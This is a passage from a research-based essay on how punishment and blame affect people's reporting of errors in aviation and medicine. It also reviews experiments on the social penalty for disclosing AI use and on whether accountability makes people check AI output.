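Naviair's managers also did much more than remove the threat of punishment. They wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms, and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists who told reporters what had come of their reports. The law also made it an offence not to report at the same time as it protected those who did. Either change should increase reporting, and the Danish figures can't separate their effects. There is also no independent count of how many losses of separation happened each year, although the true number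 seems unlikely to have tripled in twelve months.

The reports did at least lead to action. They pointed to private pilots entering runways without clearance, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a campaign in autumn 2002, and recorded cases fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. The total number of reports stayed fairly steady over that period, so people becoming less willing to report is not the obvious explanation for the fall.

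### A prosecution without a punishment

Dutch controllers had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake because a Boeing 747 was being towed across its runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. Even so, controllers' reports fell by 50%, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control provider said it was "still suffering", according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

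If that figure is right, a trial can deter reporting even when it ends without a sentence. A model that counts only fines would leave out this effect. But the figure comes from an organisation that wanted legal protection for its staff, and without a similar count from a neighbouring country, it is hard to rule out other causes.

### Europe's middle way

The Danish system influenced European law. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied across the EU since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff to report specified safety events within 72 hours. It combines this duty with a just culture.

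Employers may not penalise staff because of what they report or because someone else's report mentions them. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence, according to the Finnish agency Traficom. Every organisation must consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules on how it will apply the principle. National criminal law still applies, so the regulation doesn't rule out another prosecution like the Dutch one.

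Deciding what counts as gross negligence is difficult. Investigators often use the psychologist James Reason's substitution test, which the Global Aviation Information Network recommends. They ask whether another person with similar skills, motivation and training could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blame is probably inappropriate. In his foreword to the network's guide, Reason estimated that organisations using this approach judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. A pilot who trusts that estimate has little to fear from reporting, but still can't be sure whether a particular mistake will be judged culpable.

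Staff may not understand the regulation well enough for it to change what they do. Rudy Pont, in a master's thesis on air safety, found limited understanding of just culture and some non-compliance after the regulation came into force. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 European airline captains, who liked the idea of just culture, and concluded that its potential to increase reporting had yet to be realised. Thirteen interviews can't measure a reporting rate, but they suggest that writing protection into law doesn't ensure that people will rely on it.

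Strict enforcement of safety rules can go together with more complete reporting. Probst and Estrada (2010), summarised in a National Academies review of airport reporting, surveyed employees about the accidents they had experienced and reported. Where workers saw a poor safety climate or lax enforcement of safety rules, they left more than three accidents unreported for each one they reported. Workers whose supervisors enforced the rules had fewer accidents and reported all of them. This doesn't contradict the Danish evidence, because enforcing a rule about protective equipment is different from punishing an injury, but it is a reason not to treat leniency in general as the solution to underreporting. One airport in the same review got more reports just by training its staff, who had not known what to report or how.

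### Better hospital teams, more recorded errors

The best-known example of a misleading error count in medicine comes from Edmondson (1996), *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected well-run teams to have fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who observed the units without knowing their error rates, found that staff talked about mistakes much more openly in some units than in others. The more open units tended to have higher rates of detected errors.

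Edmondson argued that investigators found more errors in the better-led units because nurses there were more willing to reveal them. The study did not change any penalty, and with only eight units, differences in patients or workload could have produced some of the pattern. Even so, a manager who rewards the unit with the fewest recorded errors may be rewarding the one that hides them best.

When staff do file reports, they often blame somebody else. *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (Cooper, Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2017) examined 2,148 reports from family practices in England and Wales. Staff blamed a person in 45% of the reports. They blamed somebody else in 36% and accepted responsibility in only 2%. Staff can therefore use a supposedly blame-free system to blame others, which gives the people they name a reason to dislike it.

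A formal system can also help staff who find it hard to raise a problem face to face. *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (Jung et al., 2023) surveyed 89 of the 127 staff in one American radiation oncology department about psychological safety, the belief that it is safe to speak up, and matched their answers to reports filed in the previous year. Senior doctors scored 5.68 out of 7 and radiation therapists 3.56, but the senior doctors filed the fewest reports. The therapists filed an average of 1.35 each. The physicists and dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses and also had low scores, averaged 1.78.

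In interviews, staff said that typing a report felt safer than confronting a senior doctor, and that a committee would have to discuss the report. The doctors tended to raise problems in person, so an error might be corrected without being recorded.

This looks like the reverse of Edmondson's result, but she compared whole teams, while Jung and colleagues compared professions within one team. Therapists and physicists may also see more errors because checking doses is part of their work. The department did not vary the penalty for reporting, and the analysis had to leave out the 36% of reports that were anonymous, which are the most likely to come from frightened people.

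Blame can also continue after hospitals adopt a policy against it. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) found that most surveyed hospitals had adopted just culture, but concluded that its spread had not made staff less reluctant to report. This could reflect poor implementation more than a flaw in the idea, since hospitals that adopt the label may go on disciplining people much as before, but the distinction matters little to a nurse deciding whether to report a wrong dose.

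### Michigan's disclose-and-compensate programme

Hospitals, like individuals, have a reason to stay quiet about errors, because admitting one may invite a lawsuit. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate injuries, tell patients when its care had been at fault, and offer them compensation without waiting to be sued. It continued to defend care that it considered reasonable.

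Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared claims before and after the change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

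The hospital's liability costs fell as well, so honesty does not seem to have been as expensive for it as lawyers had feared. But malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, and the study had no comparison hospitals. Boothman, one of its authors, had led the programme.

A later study did have a comparison group. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands, Van Niel and colleagues, 2018) followed four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes and compared them with others that had not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes showed no significant change, and no hospital did worse. The results suggest that disclosure probably doesn't increase a hospital's liability, and that the large reductions in Michigan may not be typical.

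Neither study measures whether doctors and nurses reported more of their errors. Claims come from patients, so they can fall whatever happens to the number of errors staff report. The programmes matter here mainly because a hospital that no longer expects to lose money by admitting errors has less reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, could not find a sedative in an automated medicine cabinet. She overrode the cabinet's safeguards and took out a drug that causes paralysis, which killed her patient. She admitted the mistake straight away. The hospital dismissed her but did not report the error to the state, and regulators learned of it the following year from an anonymous tip. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and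 gross neglect, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

Candour had not protected her from prosecution, and nursing organisations warned that other nurses would keep quiet about their errors as a result. That fear is reasonable, and the fall in Dutch controllers' reports after a prosecution gives it some support. But neither the warnings nor a survey of nurses' feelings about the verdict can establish whether nurses reported fewer errors. A nurse who is angry about a conviction may still report a wrong dose the next week because the patient needs treatment.

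A convincing test would compare medication-error reports in Tennessee with those in other states, before and after the verdict, and separately measure how many errors occurred, for example by auditing patients' charts. Even that might understate the effect, since the verdict was national news and may have frightened nurses in the other states too. The test would also need to separate reports by type, because nurses might keep reporting harmless near misses but become more cautious about reporting errors that injured someone, and the total would barely change.

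The case also shows that hospitals, as well as staff, can conceal errors. Vaught told her colleagues what she had done, but the hospital did not pass the information on to the state. Protecting nurses who report errors would not have put this death in the state's records.

### What may not carry over to AI

An American pilot can report an error to NASA, which has no power over the pilot's licence. A lawyer who finds an invented citation in a filed brief has to tell the judge who may impose the sanction, and UK doctors have a similar problem with the General Medical Council. The rise in reports in 1976 suggests that it matters a great deal whether the person receiving a report can punish the person making it.

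Aviation also has one main regulator that can credibly promise not to punish people who report errors. If the FAA waives a suspension, the pilot keeps flying. A lawyer who reports an AI error may face the court, a bar association, an employer and a client, and a promise from one of them doesn't bind the others. Dutch air traffic controllers had an employer that wanted their reports but could not protect them from a prosecutor.

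Aviation errors are also relatively hard to hide. Airliners have two pilots, controllers watch them on radar, and recorders preserve much of what happened. When a Danish controller makes a mistake, a pilot may well report it first. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise a contract may be the only person who ever compares the summary with the original. When discovery is that unlikely, a ten-minute form or a moment's embarrassment could be enough to stop people reporting an error, even if the penalty is fully waived.

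The pilot will also usually know that something went wrong, because a wrong altitude appears on an instrument. A false statement in fluent AI text can look exactly like a true one, so the user may not notice it.

An AI user can report an error without mentioning the tool, whereas a pilot has no need to hide having flown an aircraft. Anonymity like NASA's would help users disclose the tool, since colleagues could not look down on someone they couldn't identify. The fall in Danish reports after 1997 suggests that people care about such exposure. But anonymity would work only if users trusted it, and a distinctive case from a small law firm may be easy to recognise even without names.

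Finally, ASRS gives no protection for accidents. It covers a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude without causing one. A doctor who catches a wrong dose in an AI-drafted prescription before the patient takes it could reasonably expect similar treatment. But a doctor who finds the mistake after it has harmed the patient would get no immunity under the same rules, despite having the strongest reason to hide it.

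## Experiments on the cost of admitting AI use

People who report an AI error usually have to admit that they used AI, and the penalty for admitting it may be enough to keep them quiet. Researchers have measured this penalty in experiments, mostly by showing participants similar work and varying the information about how it was made.

The AI users in these experiments have done nothing wrong, so participants are penalising them for using AI, not for making an error. Most of the studies just collect ratings, which measure what a worker could lose by being open about using AI. Only a few examine how workers respond to that risk.

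### Expected and actual judgments

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, about 500 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others about the tool, according to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. This is some evidence about concealment, but the participants were only predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary job.

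The second experiment largely confirmed their fears. About 1,200 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a human colleague, or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The descriptions also varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, but these made no difference to the penalty for using AI.

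In the third experiment, about 1,700 participants played hiring managers who knew their pay would depend on the performance of the candidate they chose. They chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Managers who didn't use AI themselves tended to choose non-users, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users.

In the last experiment, about 1,000 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, where raters thought AI users were slightly better suited to the work. So employees may have little reason to hide using AI if their manager uses it every day and their work obviously suits it.

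The raters did not know the people they judged. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone who already has a reputation for hard work.

### Judging the same work differently

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. If people respond to these incentives, women and older engineers will be more inclined to hide their AI use, and voluntary records will undercount it most in those groups.

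Doctors judge each other even more harshly. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read about a physician choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. In different versions, the physician used no AI, relied on it as the main decision tool, or used it only to verify a decision.

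| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Some of this penalty may be reasonable, because a doctor who lets a machine make the decision has shown less skill, at least on that occasion, than one who makes it alone. That explanation works less well for the doctor who used AI as a check and was still rated about a point lower on both skill and competence. The same clinicians rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, even though they thought less of a colleague who used it.

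The survey invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians and 276 finished it, so those who did may have had unusually strong views. They answered in August and September 2024, and opinions may have softened since. If they haven't, a doctor in New Zealand who follows the official guidance by noting where AI influenced a decision gives colleagues a reason to doubt her skill.

Patients seem to react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly, which is a reason to doubt that the penalty will fade as they replace older patients. However,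 the comparison probably overstates the penalty for disclosing AI use, because the other doctors explicitly said they never used AI, while most doctors who hide their AI use would just not mention it.

In an experiment in March and April 2026, the software company Atlassian (2026) asked 961 American office workers to rate a hypothetical colleague's email summarising a business proposal. Some saw a note saying that AI had helped, while others saw a note that didn't mention AI. Those who saw the AI disclosure were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project.

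Atlassian's headline is that participants rated the colleague "10x lazier". The text of the article doesn't give the percentages behind that ratio, so it is hard to interpret. Rises from 1% to 10% and from 6% to 60% are both tenfold, but they would mean very different things for someone deciding whether to disclose AI use.

When colleagues explained their AI use by saying it had saved time, 43% of raters would recommend them, compared with 51% when they said it had helped the team and the client. Both figures were well below the one for colleagues who hadn't mentioned AI.

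Participants whose own workplaces celebrated AI use rated open AI users as barely lazier than colleagues who had said nothing, and as more efficient. Atlassian concludes that culture is the real fix, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells AI features to workplaces. Participants also described their own teams rather than being assigned to one, and Atlassian notes that teams which celebrate AI are concentrated in technology-heavy industries. People who work there may think well of AI users whatever their managers celebrate. The result fits with the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, in which frequent AI users were more favourable to other users.

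Losing a colleague's good opinion can also mean losing their help. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people were less inclined to help a coworker who worked with AI, because they saw that person as dependent on it. With less help, there might be fewer people to notice mistakes in the work.

### Owning up or getting caught

A worker deciding whether to disclose AI use also has to consider what happens if somebody else reveals it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and trust fell after disclosure in every one. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

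- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after disclosure.

Trust still dropped when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also dropped among participants who often used AI themselves, whereas frequent users in the hiring experiment had preferred candidates who also used it. The two studies measured different things, and people can expect someone to do a job well with AI while trusting them a little less for having used it.

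Schilke said that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. So people already judge AI users less harshly for disclosing their use than for being found out, even where no employer has designed a policy to reward disclosure.

Whether the smaller loss of trust from admitting AI use is enough to encourage disclosure depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. A worker who cares only about trust should disclose if the chance of exposure is above two in three. If exposure lowers trust by 40 points, the threshold is one in two. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if the organisation enforces it strictly.

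*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 participants and found that the timing of disclosure also mattered. Participants considered a message less credible, and remembered 17% less of it, when a note at the start said that AI had produced it. If they found out only afterwards, they instead lost trust in the organisation behind the message. Participants who saw no note didn't suspect that AI was involved.

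Managers may be no better at spotting AI use. For *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues hired two master's students to write four research briefs for a consulting firm's potential clients. The students first wrote the briefs without AI, then revised them using ChatGPT 3.5. Ninety-two of the firm's managers compared the versions. Some knew which was which, and the others had to guess.

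Without disclosure, the managers could not tell which briefs used AI. They thought AI had played a part in 78% of the briefs that used it and 73% of those that didn't, a difference well within chance. They also rated the quality of the AI-assisted briefs about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. With disclosure, they estimated that the AI-assisted briefs had taken the students roughly a quarter less time than the others. Those briefs had actually taken longer, because the students produced them by revising the human versions they had already written.

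In this case, hiding AI use gave the students better marks for quality and no less credit for effort. The students did not choose whether to disclose, so the experiment measures the reward for hiding AI use but does not show how many people would hide it. The firm's managers were also judging output from an old model. A manager who works with the same analyst for years may notice a sudden change in style.

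Truthfully denying AI use didn't work very well either. When a label said that a brief involved no AI, the managers still thought in 44% of cases that AI had contributed. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) found similar suspicion in an experiment with real money. One group earned bonuses by counting emojis in a grid, and some could get the answer from a language model. A second group, 491 people in the UK, could then spend their own money to destroy those bonuses, though they gained nothing by doing so. Every target had a perfect score, so AI users and non-users had produced equally good work.

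On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI for every task. Some people destroy money in games like this without provocation, so AI use may not account for the whole 36%, but participants destroyed steadily more as the AI use they could see increased.

Participants also reacted to whether they saw a person's actual AI use or only the person's own report of it. People who reported using no AI lost more than people whose non-use was visible, presumably because participants suspected some of them of lying. But at high levels of use, people who reported their own use lost less than those whose use was visible. These results weaken the case for flatly denying AI use. They provide less evidence about keeping quiet, because everyone in the self-report group had to give an answer.

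### Freelancers with a visible record of AI use

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) is the experiment closest to real employment. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $10 each to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. A human resources specialist would score the workers afterwards, and 30% of them would get a second session at double the pay.

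Each image involved two decisions:

1. The worker chose one of 16 categories without help.
2. The worker then saw the AI's recommendation. If it differed from the first answer, the worker could keep that answer or switch to the AI's.

Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. For a randomly chosen third of them, the HR specialist would see only the percentage of correct final answers. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist's task was to pick the people who would be most accurate in another session with the same AI, so they had a good reason to use it well and faced no official penalty for using it.

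| | AI reliance private | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers used the AI less when the specialist could see their reliance on it, and they made more mistakes as a result. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers weren't noticeably more accurate, and they weren't more selective about which recommendations to follow. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private. Those workers' average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

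Almog also tried to reassure half the workers whose reliance on AI was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork. These workers avoided the AI just as much as the other half, although he had expected the reassurance to reduce the effect at least partly. Some explained that the specialist would now expect more of them, and that they had used less AI to try to meet those expectations.

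The workers seem to have worried mainly that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, they could choose whether their public feedback would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback left out AI use, 12% chose confidence. Among workers who expected the feedback to show whether they had used AI more than average, 26% did.

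The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked 93 of the rehired workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them more if the people they scored highly went on to do well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and an extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches to the AI's answer lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The next session would include the same AI, so reliance should have mattered little, even though an evaluator might reasonably take lower reliance as a sign of skill. These evaluators had all worked with their own reliance visible, which may have made them more alert to it than employers would be.

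The freelancers couldn't hide their AI use from the specialist, so they used less AI. The platform model predicted that some people would do this when concealment becomes too risky. An employer who logs every use of AI to prevent hidden use could therefore get a more complete record but slightly worse work. The effect on the work depends on the tool, however. The AI in this experiment was more accurate than any of the workers were without it. With a less reliable AI, workers who wanted to look independent might avoid some of its errors.

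Workers did have one opportunity to conceal their reliance on AI. The university's ethics committee worried that public feedback about it could harm them, so Almog asked the affected workers whether they wanted it included. About 30% asked him to leave it out. They were real workers trying to keep AI use from future employers, and none faced a sanction for an error. But the instructions had just reminded them that heavy reliance might put employers off, which probably increased the number who objected. Almog had also promised to remove the information for everyone if anyone objected, so others may have seen no need to ask.

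Pay and promotion aren't the whole explanation. In a companion study with the same task, participants used the AI less when others could see them using it, even though nobody's opinion affected their earnings.

### Hiding a mistake from a manager

None of these participants had to decide whether to admit a mistake. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the punishment for an AI error and then measures whether people report it. The experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues involve a team's error, but participants only rated who was responsible. They took more of the blame when their partner was an AI. A signer who does the same might honestly report an AI error as her own, which would leave the AI's part out of the record without any intent to conceal it.

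The closest test of whether blame makes people hide mistakes does not involve AI. In *The Honesty Penalty*, Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) put 264 laboratory participants into teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did simple sums and named the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. They made a mistake in about half the rounds.

Each worker learned privately whether they had made a mistake, and could report it or hide it. The manager then chose between two projects. The ambitious project paid everyone €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed. The backup project always paid €4. The ambitious project failed whenever either worker had made a mistake, and one time in five even if neither had, so a worker who hid a mistake could always blame bad luck. After seeing the result, the manager could deduct up to €2 in total from the two workers' pay.

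In one experiment, workers hid 34% of their mistakes. Teams that hid a mistake earned about €2.17 each, compared with €3.88 for teams that reported one. In a second experiment, workers hid 43% of their mistakes.

In the first experiment, managers deducted more from a worker who reported a mistake than from one who hid it, although they tended to be more lenient with the team as a whole when someone was honest. Each worker therefore did best when the other confessed, which gave both a reason to stay silent. Two lawyers who both signed a brief could be in the same position after one of them finds a false citation.

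The deductions were small, though, and money alone can't explain the hiding. At the rates in the first experiment, a worker's teammate reported a mistake in about one round in three. In the other rounds, hiding a mistake usually meant getting €2 instead of €4. A worker who hid a mistake therefore gave up roughly €1.30 on average, which was more than the extra deduction was likely to cost. Sloof and colleagues suspect that people also cared about how they looked. If so, people hide errors partly for a reason they also hide AI use, and removing the formal penalty would leave that reason in place.

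The researchers had expected managers to be angrier about mistakes when more money was at stake, which would lead people to hide more of them. A separate study with an imaginary scenario supported the first part of this idea. It asked 243 people to set a bonus for a mechanic in a factory where a good day brought in either $600 or $10,000. If the mechanic made a mistake and admitted it, the factory could still make $400. If the mechanic hid it, the machine broke down and the factory made nothing.

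| Average bonus | Good day worth $600 | Good day worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | $1,185 | $1,233 |
| Mechanic admitted a mistake | $874 | $674 |
| Breakdown with no admission | $408 | $377 |

The mechanic did better by confessing because a hidden mistake in this factory always caused a breakdown, but errors in AI-assisted work often cause no visible trouble. If a hidden mistake sometimes went unnoticed and the mechanic then got the full bonus, confessing would earn the mechanic more only if the chance of a breakdown was above 40% in the low-stakes factory and above 65% in the high-stakes one, on these figures. Because the bonus for honesty shrinks as the stakes rise, people would have the strongest reason to hide the most serious mistakes.

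That prediction failed in the laboratory. With real workers and real money, higher stakes didn't lead managers to punish more or workers to hide more. This contrast is a reason for caution about the other experiments in this section, since many of them also asked people to judge someone imaginary. Raters who mark down a fictional colleague for using AI might treat a real one differently. But Almog's evaluators and the people who destroyed bonuses had money at stake, and they still penalised AI users.

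Sloof and colleagues varied the stakes and whether teams stayed together, but not the rule on punishment. They cite two earlier experiments, by Utikal (2012) and by Galeotti and Rose (2024), on how possible punishment affects confessions. People in those studies confessed to choices that had benefited them, such as telling a lie, so the results are a poor guide to whether people admit honest errors. In another experiment, by Baader and colleagues (2024), managers could fire workers and again punished those who disclosed a mistake.

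The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give freelancers an AI tool with some planted errors, then have the software privately show each person the errors they missed after they submit their work. The researchers would randomly vary the penalty for a reported error, the penalty for a hidden one, and the chance of an audit. Because they planted the errors, they would know how many each person could report. They could also ask what caused each error and count how many people didn't mention the AI. Freelancers would risk only a few dollars, while a doctor might risk a licence, so the results would be more useful for comparing rules than for estimating how many professionals hide their mistakes.

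## Experiments on whether blame makes people check AI output

People who expect to be blamed for an AI error can hide it, but they can also prevent it by checking the output before they sign off on it. If blame led to enough extra checking, a punitive rule might be justified even if some errors went unreported. Psychologists have tested whether blame makes people check more since the 1990s, first with simulated cockpits and more recently with chatbots and image classifiers.

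### Automated aids before chatbots

The early experiments were about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for yourself. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew a simple desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target in line while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

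The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who didn't have to answer for anything. The students risked some embarrassment in front of a researcher, which is much milder than a fine or a lost licence.

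Professional pilots didn't respond in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave them similar chances to make mistakes in simulated flights, and imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful people feel more accountable. Pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. The same could be true of lawyers and doctors, who already sign for their work.

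Accountability may matter most when the tool is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier experiments on accountability with automation. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, which is not the case when a programmer approves AI-written code at home.

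### Answering for the result or for the procedure

Many experiments with newer AI tools don't make mistakes costly. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned only a flat payment, so wrong answers apparently didn't reduce participants' pay in those studies.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that nearly all the studies it reviewed measured whether people relied on a wrong answer, but few directly measured whether people had doubted or verified it. These studies mostly varied things like warnings, source links and explanations. They didn't vary who would be held responsible for a mistake.

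Le and Kunz's *When Humans Stop Thinking* (2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people. People accepted AI output without checking it mainly because they didn't expect to be held accountable for monitoring it. Overconfidence in the AI and lack of skill mattered less. The effect was stronger when the work was demanding and people had several things to do at once. People were also less willing to check when they shared a task, presumably because each assumed that somebody else would.

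In a summary for other researchers, Kunz and Le add that accountability for outcomes reduced the risk of errors more than accountability for following a procedure. People who had to follow steps completed them as a formality, assumed the AI had handled the rest, and let errors through.

Older research on human judgment suggests the opposite. In their widely cited review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to justify how they reached a decision than when they expect to be judged only on the result. The two findings may be compatible, because "procedure" can mean different things. A law firm can ask an associate to tick a box saying that she checked the citations, which she can do without looking anything up, or a partner can ask her how she knows that a particular case exists. Kunz and Le recommend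 asking employees what they reviewed and why they approved it, which is closer to the partner's question.

These experiments give some support to a punitive rule, because such a rule makes signers accountable for outcomes. But the participants were responding to the expectation that they would have to answer for their work, which a hospital can create without punishing anyone.

The way a company describes its AI may also weaken accountability. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that employees became lazier with AI tools that had human traits, because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper that Kropp co-wrote, gives more mixed evidence. Managers in finance and human resources reviewed documents that contained planted errors and were labelled as the work of an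 "AI tool", an "AI employee" or a person. Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference.

The label did matter among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Those who read that an "AI employee" had written the documents put about 9 percentage points less of the accountability on themselves than those who read "AI tool", and they caught about 37% of the errors, compared with 44%. They also asked for further review much more often, so some of the errors they missed might have been caught later.

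### Penalties, bonuses and effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain over-reliance on AI as a reasonable response to pay. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and a person working alone is right with probability *s*. Working alone takes effort worth *c*. A right answer earns a reward *w*, and a wrong one brings a penalty *b*. Someone who cares only about these payoffs accepts the AI's answer when

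*a* ≥ *s* − *c* / (*w* + *b*).

If a person is right 80% of the time, the effort of doing the work subtracts 2 from their payoff, and the reward and penalty are both 5, they accept the AI's answer when the AI is right more than 60% of the time. They would therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Raising the penalty to 35 increases the threshold to 75%, so the person does the work themselves.

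This is the simplest argument for punishment, but it assumes that every wrong answer is discovered. If only one in five is, and the rest earn the usual reward, the average difference between being right and being wrong is a fifth of 40, or 8, which is less than the original 10. The threshold falls to 55%, and the person goes back to accepting the AI's answer, even though the penalty is seven times as high.

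Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses rather than penalties. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted that answer or chose one themselves. One group earned the same amount for every right answer. A second group earned a bonus for each right answer they chose themselves, and a third could earn that bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

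| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose an answer themselves but gave the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

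The bonuses changed behaviour far more than accuracy. With a bonus on every image, people accepted the AI's answer about a quarter as often and did slightly worse overall. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall, and by more than seven points on the images where people had an advantage over the AI. But people also found the task more mentally demanding and finished about 7% fewer images. They rejected the AI's answer more often on images where the AI had the advantage, though their accuracy on those images still rose, partly because they could see its answer before choosing their own.

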